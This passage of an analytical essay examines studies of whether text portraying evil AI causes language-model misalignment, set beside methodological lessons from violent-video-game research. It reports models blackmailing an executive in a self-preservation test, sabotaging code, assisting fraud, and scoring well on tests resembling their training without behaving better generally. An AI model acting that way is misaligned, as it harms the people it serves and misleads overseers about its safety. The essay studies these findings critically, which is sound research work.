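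Next, they fine-tuned models on the documents in two forms. In one, GPT-4o mini tidied the human-written text but kept its content and tone. In the other, it used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. With 1,000 examples and the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), Google's Gemma 3 27B gave these results:

| Fine-tuning text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
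|---|---|---|
| Tidied human-written documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic questions and answers from the same material | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written documents mostly made the model less able to answer sensibly, while the synthetic versions produced more misalignment and far less confusion. The content of the documents still mattered, because synthetic examples based on randomly chosen documents gave a misalignment rate of only 4.0%.

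It's unclear why the synthetic versions worked better. They were written as direct answers to questions, the format a finished assistant normally uses, and in a language model's own style. Vetter and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They also used only one seed, and each rate comes from answers to only eight questions. Since they fine-tuned finished assistants on text about many kinds of harmful character, their results can't provide a correction factor for studies that pretrain models on text about AI. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that a thousand synthetic documents have the same effect as a thousand natural ones.

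Even harmless training text can produce some apparent misalignment. After Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. If researchers compare a model trained on AI portrayals only with the original model, they could mistake this general side effect of training for the effect of the portrayal.

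The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best evidence about natural text because it removed real web pages. The 14-point fall on matched questions is more relevant than the effect of the synthetic negative documents, even though the filter was blunt and each model was run only once.

### Why funnel plots and PET don't work yet

The methods that psychologists used to test for selective reporting in research on violent games would be hard to apply to studies of AI portrayals. There are only about a dozen experiments, which is close to the range in which PET, one of those methods, becomes unstable even under good conditions. The experiments also differ in almost every respect.

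The effects measured in studies of AI portrayals aren't independent. OpenAI reused the documents and questions from Tice and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues used some of the same documents in their work on trust. Several teams started from the same families of open models. Within a study, many effects share one baseline model, so a chance error in that model affects them all. A funnel plot that showed each effect as a separate point would overstate the amount of evidence.

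Researchers also don't agree on how to measure effect size. One study reports the share of misaligned choices between two options, another the rate of blackmail, and another the money sent to a partner in a game. Converting these results to Cohen's d doesn't solve the problem, because d depends on a standard deviation and researchers can choose between two. The rise from 45% to 51% is a d of about 0.12 if each answer is an observation, but 1.5 if each training run is an observation and the standard deviation across runs is 4 points.

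The standard error raises the same difficulty, which invalidates PET if researchers calculate standard errors from the number of questions. PET predicts the result of a study with a standard error of zero, which in this case would be a study where one trained model answers infinitely many questions. That result would still contain all the random variation from the training run and all the bias from choosing the run after seeing its results. A study with 10,000 questions and one run per condition would sit at the top of the funnel plot, where readers expect the most trustworthy evidence.

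In psychology, a small study has few participants. The closest counterpart here is a study with few independently trained models, and nearly all the portrayal experiments have the minimum of one model in each group. A large effect can still stand out in such an experiment, because two models trained the same way are much more alike than two people are.

Evaluating too few test answers is a separate source of error. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared models trained on different learning schedules and found that the largest gaps in their scores shrank as the number of evaluated answers grew. Some apparent differences between runs are therefore noise from short tests. A study can be small because it has few test answers, few runs, or both.

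Model size would be a misleading substitute in a funnel plot, though it may seem suitable because large models are expensive and get fewer experiments. Minder and colleagues found a bigger benefit from early comments in their larger model, and the documents that Baines and colleagues used had no effect on their smallest model. If portrayals do affect large models more, model size will be related to effect size even when every team publishes all its results.

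### What AI researchers can do that psychologists can't

An AI researcher can train the same model on the same text again from the same starting point, changing only the seed, and measure how much the results vary between runs. A doubtful result needs no statistical correction if someone has the resources to repeat the experiment.

Researchers can also share the models they experiment on. Tice and colleagues released their models, documents and test questions. Anyone with modest computing resources can run new tests on those models, and OpenAI tried the same documents on a different model. Gupta and colleagues could measure the judge's influence because they had access to existing answers from another team's models.

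Another advantage of a portrayal experiment is that the researchers decide what each model reads, so no earlier preference for stories about evil machines can explain the result. They need several randomly assigned runs in each condition to estimate chance error soundly, but even a single pair of runs lets them avoid the long argument over which covariates to include.

These advantages depend on access to the models. Outsiders can rerun an experiment on an open model with seven billion parameters if they have the money. They can't rerun the experiments on the o4-mini-sized models that OpenAI trained or on Anthropic's versions of Claude, and those experiments are the closest to the systems people use.

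## Which way do the interests of AI labs and advocates push?

Readers know only what OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish about experiments on their own models. The companies have a stake in the results, and so does nearly everyone else who writes about AI portrayals.

An AI company benefits if portrayals of AI matter a lot, because misbehaviour that comes from internet fiction looks less like a fault in the company's own training, and synthetic stories are an inexpensive remedy. But people can then reasonably expect the company to remove text that it knows makes its models dangerous. A company that presents its post-training as reliable would also prefer pretraining text to have little effect.

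Independent researchers gain attention by finding a large effect. Tice and colleagues wrote of "establishing the field of alignment pretraining", and researchers can't establish a new field without an effect to study.

People who produce favourable stories about AI have an even clearer interest. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook sought about $5,000 for the work that became the Hyperstition project. He guessed that training sets contain about 700 million words of fiction about misbehaving AI and 300 million about good AI, and that he could double the amount about good AI for $7,000. That would raise the favourable share of AI fiction from 30% to 46%. But the new stories would make up only 0.03% of a trillion-word training set, compared with about 1% for the documents that Tice and colleagues added.

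Silverbook hoped that users would eventually pay for their own computing, but he was unusually frank about the limits of his approach. He wrote that any plan for safe AI that depended on a nice internet was already doomed, and his project later reported only mildly positive results. The blogger Scott Alexander, who ran the programme that funded Silverbook's cheerful AI stories, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, one of the best-known frightening ones.

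People who write frightening scenarios about AI have reason to find the effect small, since a large one would mean that their warnings do harm. Tice and colleagues based their featured test question, about an AI designing its successor, on a passage from *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published. The project's argument that post-training matters more than pretraining text therefore comes from an interested party. The argument should still be judged on the evidence, some of which supports it, including OpenAI's later experiment.

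### Anthropic's announcement of May 2026

Anthropic published its research on the blackmail test on 8 May 2026 in a thread on X, a short post for general readers, and a longer technical post. In the thread, which Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the next sentence, which appears in Futurism's *Blame Game*, Anthropic said its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

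In the short post, Kutasov and colleagues made the broader and safer claim that the blackmail came mainly from the pretrained model, which post-training had failed to correct, rather than from badly chosen rewards. They didn't name science fiction as the source. As evidence, they described a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training on a smaller model, in which the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off.

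In the technical post, Kutasov and colleagues did mention science fiction, writing that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from it. They hypothesized that a model falls back on pretraining, and said they could not fully explain several findings. They were also unsure why the positive stories worked. The stories portrayed characters with good psychological habits, such as setting healthy boundaries, but any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well.

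Anthropic hedged in the thread, writing "we believe". The thread differed from the short post mainly in how much Anthropic claimed. The experiments are much stronger evidence that pretraining played a role than that one kind of text within it did. Anthropic also wrote little in the thread about its own part, although the main explanation in the technical post is the gap in the company's safety training. The thread linked to the short post first and to the technical post only in its last message.

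The claims about the remedy also need care. According to the short post, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. But Kutasov and colleagues disclosed in the technical post that Anthropic had trained both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the first model in that series, on scenarios resembling the test. They warned that such training can lower the rate measured by the test without making a model much better behaved in general, and reported that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

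### How the press retold it

Most of the coverage described what Anthropic called "internet text" as fiction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) both did so in their headlines. Felton's *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* (2026) kept the uncertainty in its headline but also named science fiction. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic thought fictional stories were the reason. Anthropic's phrase also covers news reports and safety researchers' warnings, though the technical post gave journalists some basis for singling out science fiction.

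The body of an article was often more careful than its headline. The Next Web called the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete, and noted that 96% was not a real-world rate because the researchers had built the scenario to tempt the model. But it wrongly credited the elimination of the blackmail to a training set in which fictional AI characters face the same kind of pressure and choose differently. The positive stories weren't about blackmail, and the training examples that resembled the test were separate from those stories.

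A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution went furthest from the evidence. The blogger quoted the sentence about internet text, left out the one about post-training, and concluded that the social return to a positive world view had never been higher. None of the experiments examined people's general outlook. He also said he had raised the idea before and met mostly hostility, so he had some reason to welcome the news.

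### Lermen's criticism and the replies

In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026), Simon Lermen accused Anthropic of promoting a theory that its research barely tested. The theory, which he called "hyperstition", is that text about misaligned AI causes misaligned AI. He pointed out that the most effective training in the study taught Claude to reason about users' ethical dilemmas, while stories about admirable AI worked less well. He called the theory "all too convenient" for an AI company and urged readers to be sceptical of Anthropic's motives.

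Lermen also objected to where the theory puts the blame. He acknowledged that Anthropic had never explicitly blamed novelists or critics, but many people who shared the thread read it as blaming them, and he faulted the company for not correcting them. He argued that if stories about murderous machines did make an AI murderous, the company that trained it on them would be responsible. Most of the writers had no idea that anyone would use their work for this. Lermen disclosed that he has a stake in the question, because he writes critiques of AI companies and the theory puts pressure on such critics to keep quiet.

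Several readers defended Anthropic. One argued that the cause was worth discussing because it affects the choice of remedy. If bad post-training data had caused Claude to blackmail people, developers could look for that data and fix it. Another argued that advice about dilemmas could be the best remedy even if fiction had caused the blackmail, and that the success of the positive stories showed that pretraining-style text can change this behaviour.

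Lermen replied with two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude might have copied human blackmailers from stories with no AI in them, or its later training might have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency.

He has the better of this exchange, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to stories about evil AI as the cause, 30% to stories about human blackmailers and 20% to a drive from later training. If positive stories would reduce blackmail with a probability of 90% under each explanation, then after they succeed the chance that evil-AI stories were the cause is

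(.50 × .9) / (.50 × .9 + .30 × .9 + .20 × .9) = .50

The result should leave the reader no more confident than before, because it would favour one explanation only if that explanation made the success more likely than the others did. His critics are right that the finding is useful evidence about what training text can do, but Anthropic made a claim in its thread about what had already happened.

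Lermen's suspicion about motives is harder to support. He showed that the idea recurs at Anthropic, including in a January 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and in a February post by senior staff about the characters that models play. A company looking for an excuse would return to the idea often, but so would researchers who sincerely believed it, and one reply attributed the pattern to sincere belief. Another reader counted only three passing mentions in Amodei's 22,000-word essay.

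Anthropic has also published much that a company looking for excuses might have left out. In the technical post, it described the gap in its own safety training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reported four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the report, works at Anthropic and also contributed to the May post.

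### The remark about policymakers

Critics have also suspected Anthropic of the opposite motive, wanting to alarm people. In March, Willison (2026) posted a remark that a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team had made to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus. The researcher said that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" and that the results had to be "visceral enough to land with people". Willison posted the remark without the surrounding conversation.

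The remark explains that the team wanted a vivid demonstration to make the risk real to people who had never thought about it. A quick reader could mistake it for a confession that the result was propaganda, but it doesn't suggest that anyone invented the result, and models from other companies behaved similarly. According to The Next Web, Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive as often as Claude Opus 4 did, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

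The remark does affect how we should read those percentages. Researchers who want a striking demonstration will look for a scenario that produces one, so the rate of misbehavior in that scenario is a poor guide to how often models misbehave in less dramatic situations. This is a reasonable way to show that a model can misbehave, but it is less suitable for finding out why, because a scenario built for dramatic effect may prompt the model to continue the drama, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect Claude did. They later used the same scenario to compare remedies and to argue about causes.

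Anthropic has used the blackmail test first as a warning and then as an example of a problem it had solved. A critic can find a motive for either use, which is a good reason not to treat a motive as evidence that a result is wrong.

### What companies publish and what they hold back

OpenAI's experiment is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that companies report only results that let them blame the internet. Portrayals of AI made little difference on realistic tests, which weakens both that excuse and the case for changing the portrayals as an easy remedy. OpenAI said it was sharing the results early to encourage further research. But publishing them probably did OpenAI little harm, because another group had written the documents used in the experiment. One of that group's researchers was more hopeful about the results, saying that the documents had taken about three days to make and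 that better ones could do more.

Tice and colleagues also reported results that suited neither them nor the people who supplied their stories. They thanked Silverbook's team for the stories, but reported that training on stories worked much less well than training on their own documents. They also thanked Lermen for discussions, which suggests that the field is small.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, gives direct evidence of selective disclosure in another area of AI research. It examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differ only by chance, the best will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Several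 of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with those companies, and the ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Companies also control which of their researchers' papers are published. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to publish work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad beside rivals. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that an economist had left over the issue. OpenAI disputed this. Both reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and neither concerns AI portrayals.

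The best evidence that funding is related to findings comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results when the manufacturer had sponsored them. That figure shouldn't be applied to AI portrayals, because a drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, while an AI company could want a portrayal effect to be large or small. The companies' published results don't clearly favour large or small effects. Anthropic found that positive stories reduced blackmail, most of the effect that Hu and colleagues found at Anthropic disappeared after post-training, and OpenAI found little effect on realistic tests. With so few studies, even a strong tendency to suppress one kind of result could go unnoticed.

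In the technical post, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that trying many variants of their training data was among the most important parts of the work. Developers have to work this way, but it resembles Meta's private testing if they choose the best variant by its score on the same test that they then report. If they had tried 27 variants that had no effect, and chance moved the misalignment rate by a standard deviation of 4 points, the best variant would still appear to lower the rate from 22% to about 14%. Selection of that kind could explain the fall to 15% from examples of Claude simply resisting temptation, but it couldn't plausibly explain the fall to about 1% from the ethical advice.

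## Which safeguards would help, judging by what they did for violent-game research?

After researchers statistically corrected existing studies for bias, their estimates of the laboratory effect of violent games still ranged from about .02 to .15. Some researchers have since tried to keep bias out of new studies by fixing their plans in advance, recording play more accurately and publishing their data.

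### Plans fixed before the results

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents’ aggressive behaviour*, surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a parent or other carer for each. The study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results.

The plan removed several choices that had caused problems in earlier work. Teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and estimated their playing time. A coder who didn't know the study's purpose looked up whether each game carried the official European violence badge. Carers rather than the teenagers rated aggressive behaviour. By contrast, Przybylski and Weinstein found that researchers had calculated exposure to violent games in several ways in papers based on a single dataset from Singapore.

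After adjustment for sex and for the teenagers' own reports of how aggressive they generally were, the correlation between violent play and aggressive behaviour was .01, with a 95% interval from −.08 to .10. The planned comparison was with the average from earlier surveys, .21, which is well above the interval.

The data were public, and six years later *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) used them to reach the opposite conclusion, that violent play is associated with aggression. It objects to the carers' questionnaire as a measure of aggression, codes exposure to violence in more detail, and drops control variables it considers excessive. The project seems to have begun as *Media effects research*, a 2022 dissertation by Miles-Novelo, whose advisers included Craig Anderson and Douglas Gentile.

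The original correlations make it possible to check how much the controls matter. Before any adjustment, violent play correlated at .078 with the carers' ratings. The teenagers' reports of their own physical aggression correlated at .622 with those ratings and at .108 with violent play. Adjusting for that one variable gives

(.078 − .622 × .108) / √((1 − .622²)(1 − .108²)) = .01

Adjusting only for sex gives about .065, which is close to the averages in the longitudinal reviews. The choice between .065 and .01 therefore depends on whether a teenager's general aggressiveness leads to violent play or partly results from it. Preregistration can't settle that, because researchers can preregister a doubtful control too. But even the unadjusted .078 is far below .21, so the finding that earlier surveys reported larger correlations doesn't depend on the disputed control.

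The critics chose their measures after the null result was public, so they had some of the freedom that the registered report had given up. Their coding may still be better, but testing that would require fixing it in advance and using it on a new group of teenagers.

Preregistration is also weaker when the data already exist. Public Health Post's *Predicting Youth Aggression* describes a preregistered reanalysis of an older dataset whose owners seemed to have calculated game exposure differently across studies. The reanalysis found no relationship between early exposure to aggressive games and later problem behaviour. Its plan limited what the analysts could do, but others had already published findings from the same data.

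Evidence from psychology as a whole suggests that registered reports change what readers see. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and in 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. If the two sets of studies were otherwise alike and selective publication explained the whole gap, positive results would have to be

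(.96 / .04) / (.44 / .56) = 31

times as likely to be published as negative ones. That is about as severe as the selection that Mathur and VanderWeele calculated would reduce the average effect on aggressive behaviour from .18 to .10. The real ratio is probably lower. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and p-hacking can turn a negative result into a positive one without anyone hiding a study.

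For an AI-portrayal experiment, a registered plan would have to name one main comparison before the first training run. It would specify the documents, the dose, the training stage, the checkpoint, the prompts, the test, the judge and the score that counts as misaligned. If Tice and colleagues had named one of their 24 post-training estimates in advance, readers would know to treat that one as the test of the hypothesis and the others as exploratory. A team should still publish the estimates it didn't name.

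Registration is easier to get around in AI research than in survey research. A psychologist can't see the answers before collecting them, but anyone with a trained model can quietly run a test, dislike the result and register a different test. A plan filed after training therefore offers little protection unless someone else holds the test. Outsiders should write the final questions and keep them secret until the models are finished. This would also stop a team from writing its training documents to match its test, as Tice and colleagues deliberately did.

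Developers who try many variants of their training data could keep using their own tests to choose among them, then run the outsiders' test once on the variant they choose. The outsiders would need to include some questions that resemble the training documents and some tests that don't, because the effects found so far mostly shrink as the tests become less like the documents.

### What a null result is worth

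A fixed plan doesn't make a small study informative. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues pointed out in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* that both camps in the violent-game dispute had treated nonsignificant results as proof of no difference. Researchers who believed that violent games increase aggression would test two games on perhaps 20 people, find no significant difference in difficulty or excitement, and conclude that the games were well matched, while sceptics took a nonsignificant difference in aggression as proof that the games were harmless.

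A Bayes factor avoids this mistake by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose an experiment with 40 participants finds an effect of d = 0.1. Hilgard and colleagues calculated that this result is only 1.6 times as probable if there is no effect as if the effect is 0.43, the size reported in the 2010 review. With 200 participants, the ratio rises to 12.

The same calculation applies to trained models. Suppose that rates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the models trained on negative and ordinary text turn out to have exactly the same average misalignment rate. With n runs in each condition, the evidence for no effect over a 6-point effect is

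exp(n × 6² / (4 × 4²))

For one run each, this comes to 1.8, so a perfect tie would hardly change anyone's mind. It rises to 51 for seven runs each. Without this figure, readers could take negative findings such as OpenAI's as showing that portrayals have no effect on realistic tests.

The method requires researchers to say what size of effect they are trying to rule out. Przybylski and Weinstein believed theirs was the first study of violent games to specify a minimum effect of interest. Researchers studying AI portrayals could do the same by stating, for example, that a rise of less than 3 points after post-training would be too small to justify filtering the training text.

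### Better records of exposure

Most surveys ask players to remember how much they play, and players' estimates are inaccurate. *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) instead used playing times that Electronic Arts and Square Enix supplied from their own records. These covered 2,580 people who played *Apex Legends* or *Outriders* and who answered up to three surveys over six weeks.

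Players who spent more time than usual on the games were no angrier over the following two weeks. On the central estimate, an *Apex Legends* player would have to play an extra 50 hours a day to lower their anger by half a point on a seven-point scale.

The estimate is less precise than that figure suggests. The largest standardised effect was −.03, with an interval from −.20 to .13, which includes the .06 to .08 found in the longitudinal reviews. At the top of the interval for *Apex Legends*, 1.6 extra hours a day would raise anger by half a point. Accurate records of play can't make up for the study's other problems. It measured anger with a single question and didn't measure aggressive behaviour. Only 0.18% of the *Apex Legends* players and 2.78% of the *Outriders* players the companies invited agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of the final sample remained by the third survey.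 If people who find shooting games relaxing are more willing to take part, the study would miss harm to everyone else.

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, surveyed 3,010 Czech players, aged 11 to 16 at the start, four times, six months apart. The study used independent ratings to measure the violence in the games the players named. It separated two questions that earlier studies had often mixed together: whether teenagers who generally play more violent games are generally more aggressive, and whether a teenager who moves to more violent games than usual then becomes more aggressive than usual.

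Teenagers' exposure to violent games correlated with physical aggression (.24) and verbal aggression (.12). The six estimates of its effect on later aggression ranged from −.08 to .06, and none was significant. These data also had weaknesses. The study measured exposure by the rating of the most violent game each teenager named, however long they played it, and only 1,052 participants remained in the fourth survey.

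Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman reanalysed the public data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). They criticised the original study's measures, its missing data and its model, which they thought had too many parameters. Using simpler models, they found a strong positive association when comparing teenagers with one another, but a negative one when comparing each teenager with themselves over time. Lacko and colleagues replied in *Analytical Robustness or Theoretical Preservation?* that the reanalysis depended on a narrow set of choices. They tried other specifications and found some inconsistencies, but no consistent support for the General Aggression Model, Anderson and Bushman's theory, on which much of this research relies.

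Open data helped the two teams agree on much of the pattern in the data, despite the tone of their dispute. Both found that players of violent games tend to be more aggressive, and neither found that moving to more violent games made a teenager more aggressive later. They still disagree about what the first finding means.

In a portrayal experiment, researchers know exactly what text each model was trained on, so the measure of behaviour is more likely to be wrong than the measure of exposure. For commercial models, exposure is harder to measure, because outsiders can test the behaviour but can't see the training text. Silverbook had to guess how many words of fiction about misbehaving AI a training set contains. Companies could publish the share of their training text that concerns AI, along with ratings of a random sample by people who don't know how the models behave. Even then, comparing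 two companies' models would be like comparing heavy and light players of violent games, since the models differ in far more than their training text about AI.

### Finding errors, and getting them corrected

Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman's 2012 paper "Boom, Headshot!" reported that people who played a violent shooting game with a gun-shaped controller then fired more shots at a mannequin's head. Patrick Markey noticed an oddity in the statistics and asked for the data in September 2013. He received a file in April 2014, after appealing to the journal, according to Vice's *Two Researchers Challenged a Scientific Study About Violent Video Games*. In January 2015 he and Malte Elson reported their concerns to Ohio State University. The university later sent them materials that included two versions of the dataset, which placed some participants in different experimental conditions.

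A university panel recommended retraction in October 2015, but the journal first let Bushman try to replicate the study and did not retract the paper until January 2017, more than three years after Markey's first question. By then the American Psychological Association had included the paper in its 2015 technical report. The original data were missing, according to Retraction Watch's *“Boom, headshot!” Disputed video game paper retracted*. Yucel (2017), Ohio State's research integrity officer, wrote to Bushman that there was no evidence he had taken part in or known about the data manipulation.

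Bushman believed that Markey wanted to ruin his reputation, according to Quartz's *Two studies suggesting a link between violent video games and real-life behavior*. Whatever Markey's motive, other people could check the irregularities. But after Markey and Elson published documents from the investigation, Ohio State complained to their universities. Markey's university cleared him within weeks, while Elson, who had no permanent post, waited a year. Ohio State then decided to share less with people who report problems.

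The second case involved much larger samples. Hilgard read a 2018 paper by Qian Zhang of Southwest University in Chongqing and found that the numbers in its tables were inconsistent. Another psychologist, Arlin James Benjamin Jr., recounts in *Now about those Youth and Society retractions involving Qian Zhang* (2019) that he found errors by running two of Zhang's papers through Statcheck, a program that checks whether reported statistics are consistent. Zhang issued a correction, but it mostly added a digit to the test statistics so that they matched the claimed significance.

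Hilgard found the more serious problems when he obtained raw data, as he describes in *I tried to report scientific misconduct. How did it go?* (2021). In an experiment that had supposedly assigned children to films at random, girls and aggressive children were far more likely to have watched the nonviolent one. People who are quick on one part of a reaction-time test are normally quick on the other, but in these data the speeds on the two parts were unrelated. Papers about different experiments also contained very similar tables.

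Southwest University concluded that Zhang lacked statistical knowledge but found insufficient evidence of fraud. Zhang denies manipulating data and has called the errors an honest mistake.

Journals responded at very different speeds. *Youth & Society* retracted two papers about two months after Hilgard sent it his full evidence (Retraction Watch, *Journal retracts two papers linking exposure to violence to aggressive behavior*, 2019). *Personality and Individual Differences* took ten months to decide on a retraction and another 18 to publish it (Retraction Watch, *Which takes longer to produce*, 2022). *Aggressive Behavior*, whose editor was Craig Anderson, took 15 months and issued a correction saying that the children had chosen their own cartoon. The original paper had reported exactly 1,524 children in each group. Even if the two cartoons were equally popular, the chance of an exact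 tie among 3,048 children is about 1.4%.

That one experiment had more participants than all 33 tests in Anderson and Bushman's 2001 review combined, so a meta-analysis could give it enormous weight. *Research linking violent entertainment to aggression retracted* reports that West, a doctoral student, had doubts about the study but added it to his meta-analysis after a reviewer asked for a wider search. *Aggressive Behavior* published his analysis, and he later learned that the journal had been investigating Zhang's paper at the time.

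Critics of violent-game research could find the worst problems only with the raw data, so a study of AI portrayals should release every answer its models gave, the judge's score for each and the code that turned scores into a rate. An automatic check could then recompute the published figures, much as Statcheck does. Hilgard also found that each check worked only once, because journals and universities showed Zhang the irregularities and his next papers avoided them. Some checks on portrayal studies should therefore be unpredictable.

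Released weights let outsiders run new tests, but they don't show what text the model was trained on or how many other models the team trained. The most direct check is for someone else to repeat the training run. A funder could set aside money to repeat a few published runs chosen at random, which would give every team a reason to keep accurate records.

### How many runs, and at what cost?

A single run per condition can't separate the effect of the text from chance variation between runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the change that researchers want to detect, the number of runs they need in each condition is about

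2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. With σ at 4 points and Δ at 6, the answer is seven. At about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip and $35,000 per model, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the totals are:

| Change to detect | Runs per condition | H100 hours for two conditions | Approximate cost |
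|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 28 | 1,120,000 | $1,960,000 |
| 6 points | 7 | 280,000 | $490,000 |
| 12 points | 2 | 80,000 | $140,000 |

These figures assume that researchers already know σ. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, the 6-point test needs eight runs per condition instead of seven. If σ is really 2 points, two runs per condition would be enough for a 6-point change. So the most useful first step may be to repeat the baseline alone, but a few repeats won't estimate σ precisely. If five runs had a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5. Twenty runs would narrow that range to about 3.0 to 5.8.

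Midtraining makes repetition much cheaper. It accounted for 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used before post-training, so if cost is proportional to tokens, it takes about 1,800 of the 20,000 hours. A team could pretrain one model on ordinary text, make 14 copies, and midtrain seven on negative documents and seven on ordinary text:

18,200 + 14 × 1,800 = 43,400 hours

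This is less than a sixth of 280,000. Starting from a released model would save the first 18,200 hours as well. The changes are also likely to be easier to detect, because when Tice and colleagues added negative documents only in midtraining, the effect measured before post-training was much larger.

All 14 copies share one pretrained model, so the result might depend on some peculiarity of that model. A better design would pretrain three models with different seeds and midtrain ten copies of each, five on each kind of text. Comparing copies of the same model would cancel out much of what is peculiar to it, and repeating the comparison across three models would show whether the effect is consistent. This would take about 109,000 hours, well under half the time the full design would take.

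Researchers also can't answer every question with midtraining experiments. Some effects may depend on early exposure, as in the study by Minder and colleagues. An experiment on synthetic documents added late in training, however precise, can't test the worry about ordinary web text, which models are trained on throughout pretraining.

### A public register, and plans that opponents write together

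Registered reports protect only the studies that researchers submit. To learn how many others exist, the field needs a public register where researchers list each training run before it starts. Each entry would record the training text, the seed, the planned tests and, later, the outcome or the reason for stopping. A reviewer could then count the missing results, which psychologists have had to estimate from the shape of a funnel plot.

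Companies will object that such entries reveal their plans. They could file a sealed entry with a public date and open it after a year, or when they publish. Pilot runs are a harder problem. If the register exempts them, companies can relabel any disappointing run as a pilot, but if it includes every small test, nobody will keep it up to date. Requiring entries only for runs above a set amount of computing time would be crude but easy to check, and the threshold should be low enough to include midtraining runs.

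A register would not have prevented the argument over the British survey, because both sides knew about the study and disagreed about its measures. To address that disagreement, supporters and critics of the violent-game effect would have had to design a study together. They could have agreed beforehand on how to rate the games and whether to control for general aggressiveness. Where they couldn't agree, they could have planned both analyses and said what each result would mean.

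The last step matters because supporters of a theory can reconcile it with almost any result if they interpret the result afterwards. *Analytical Robustness or Theoretical Preservation?* makes this complaint about the General Aggression Model. Researchers on AI portrayals have similar freedom when they use salience to explain an improvement after training on negative documents. They should predict that improvement in the plan if they expect it, and otherwise treat the salience explanation as a new hypothesis for the next experiment.

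The disagreement between the AI Futures Project and the reader who thought that models fall back on pretraining in unfamiliar situations is a good candidate for a joint study. The two sides could replace unfavourable writing about AI with neutral writing in the pretraining text of half the models. Outsiders could then test all the models in situations that their shared post-training hadn't covered. The experiment concerns ordinary pretraining text, so it can't use the midtraining shortcut. Seven runs per condition would cost roughly half a million dollars before post-training, and the need for models large enough to act as agents would raise the cost further.
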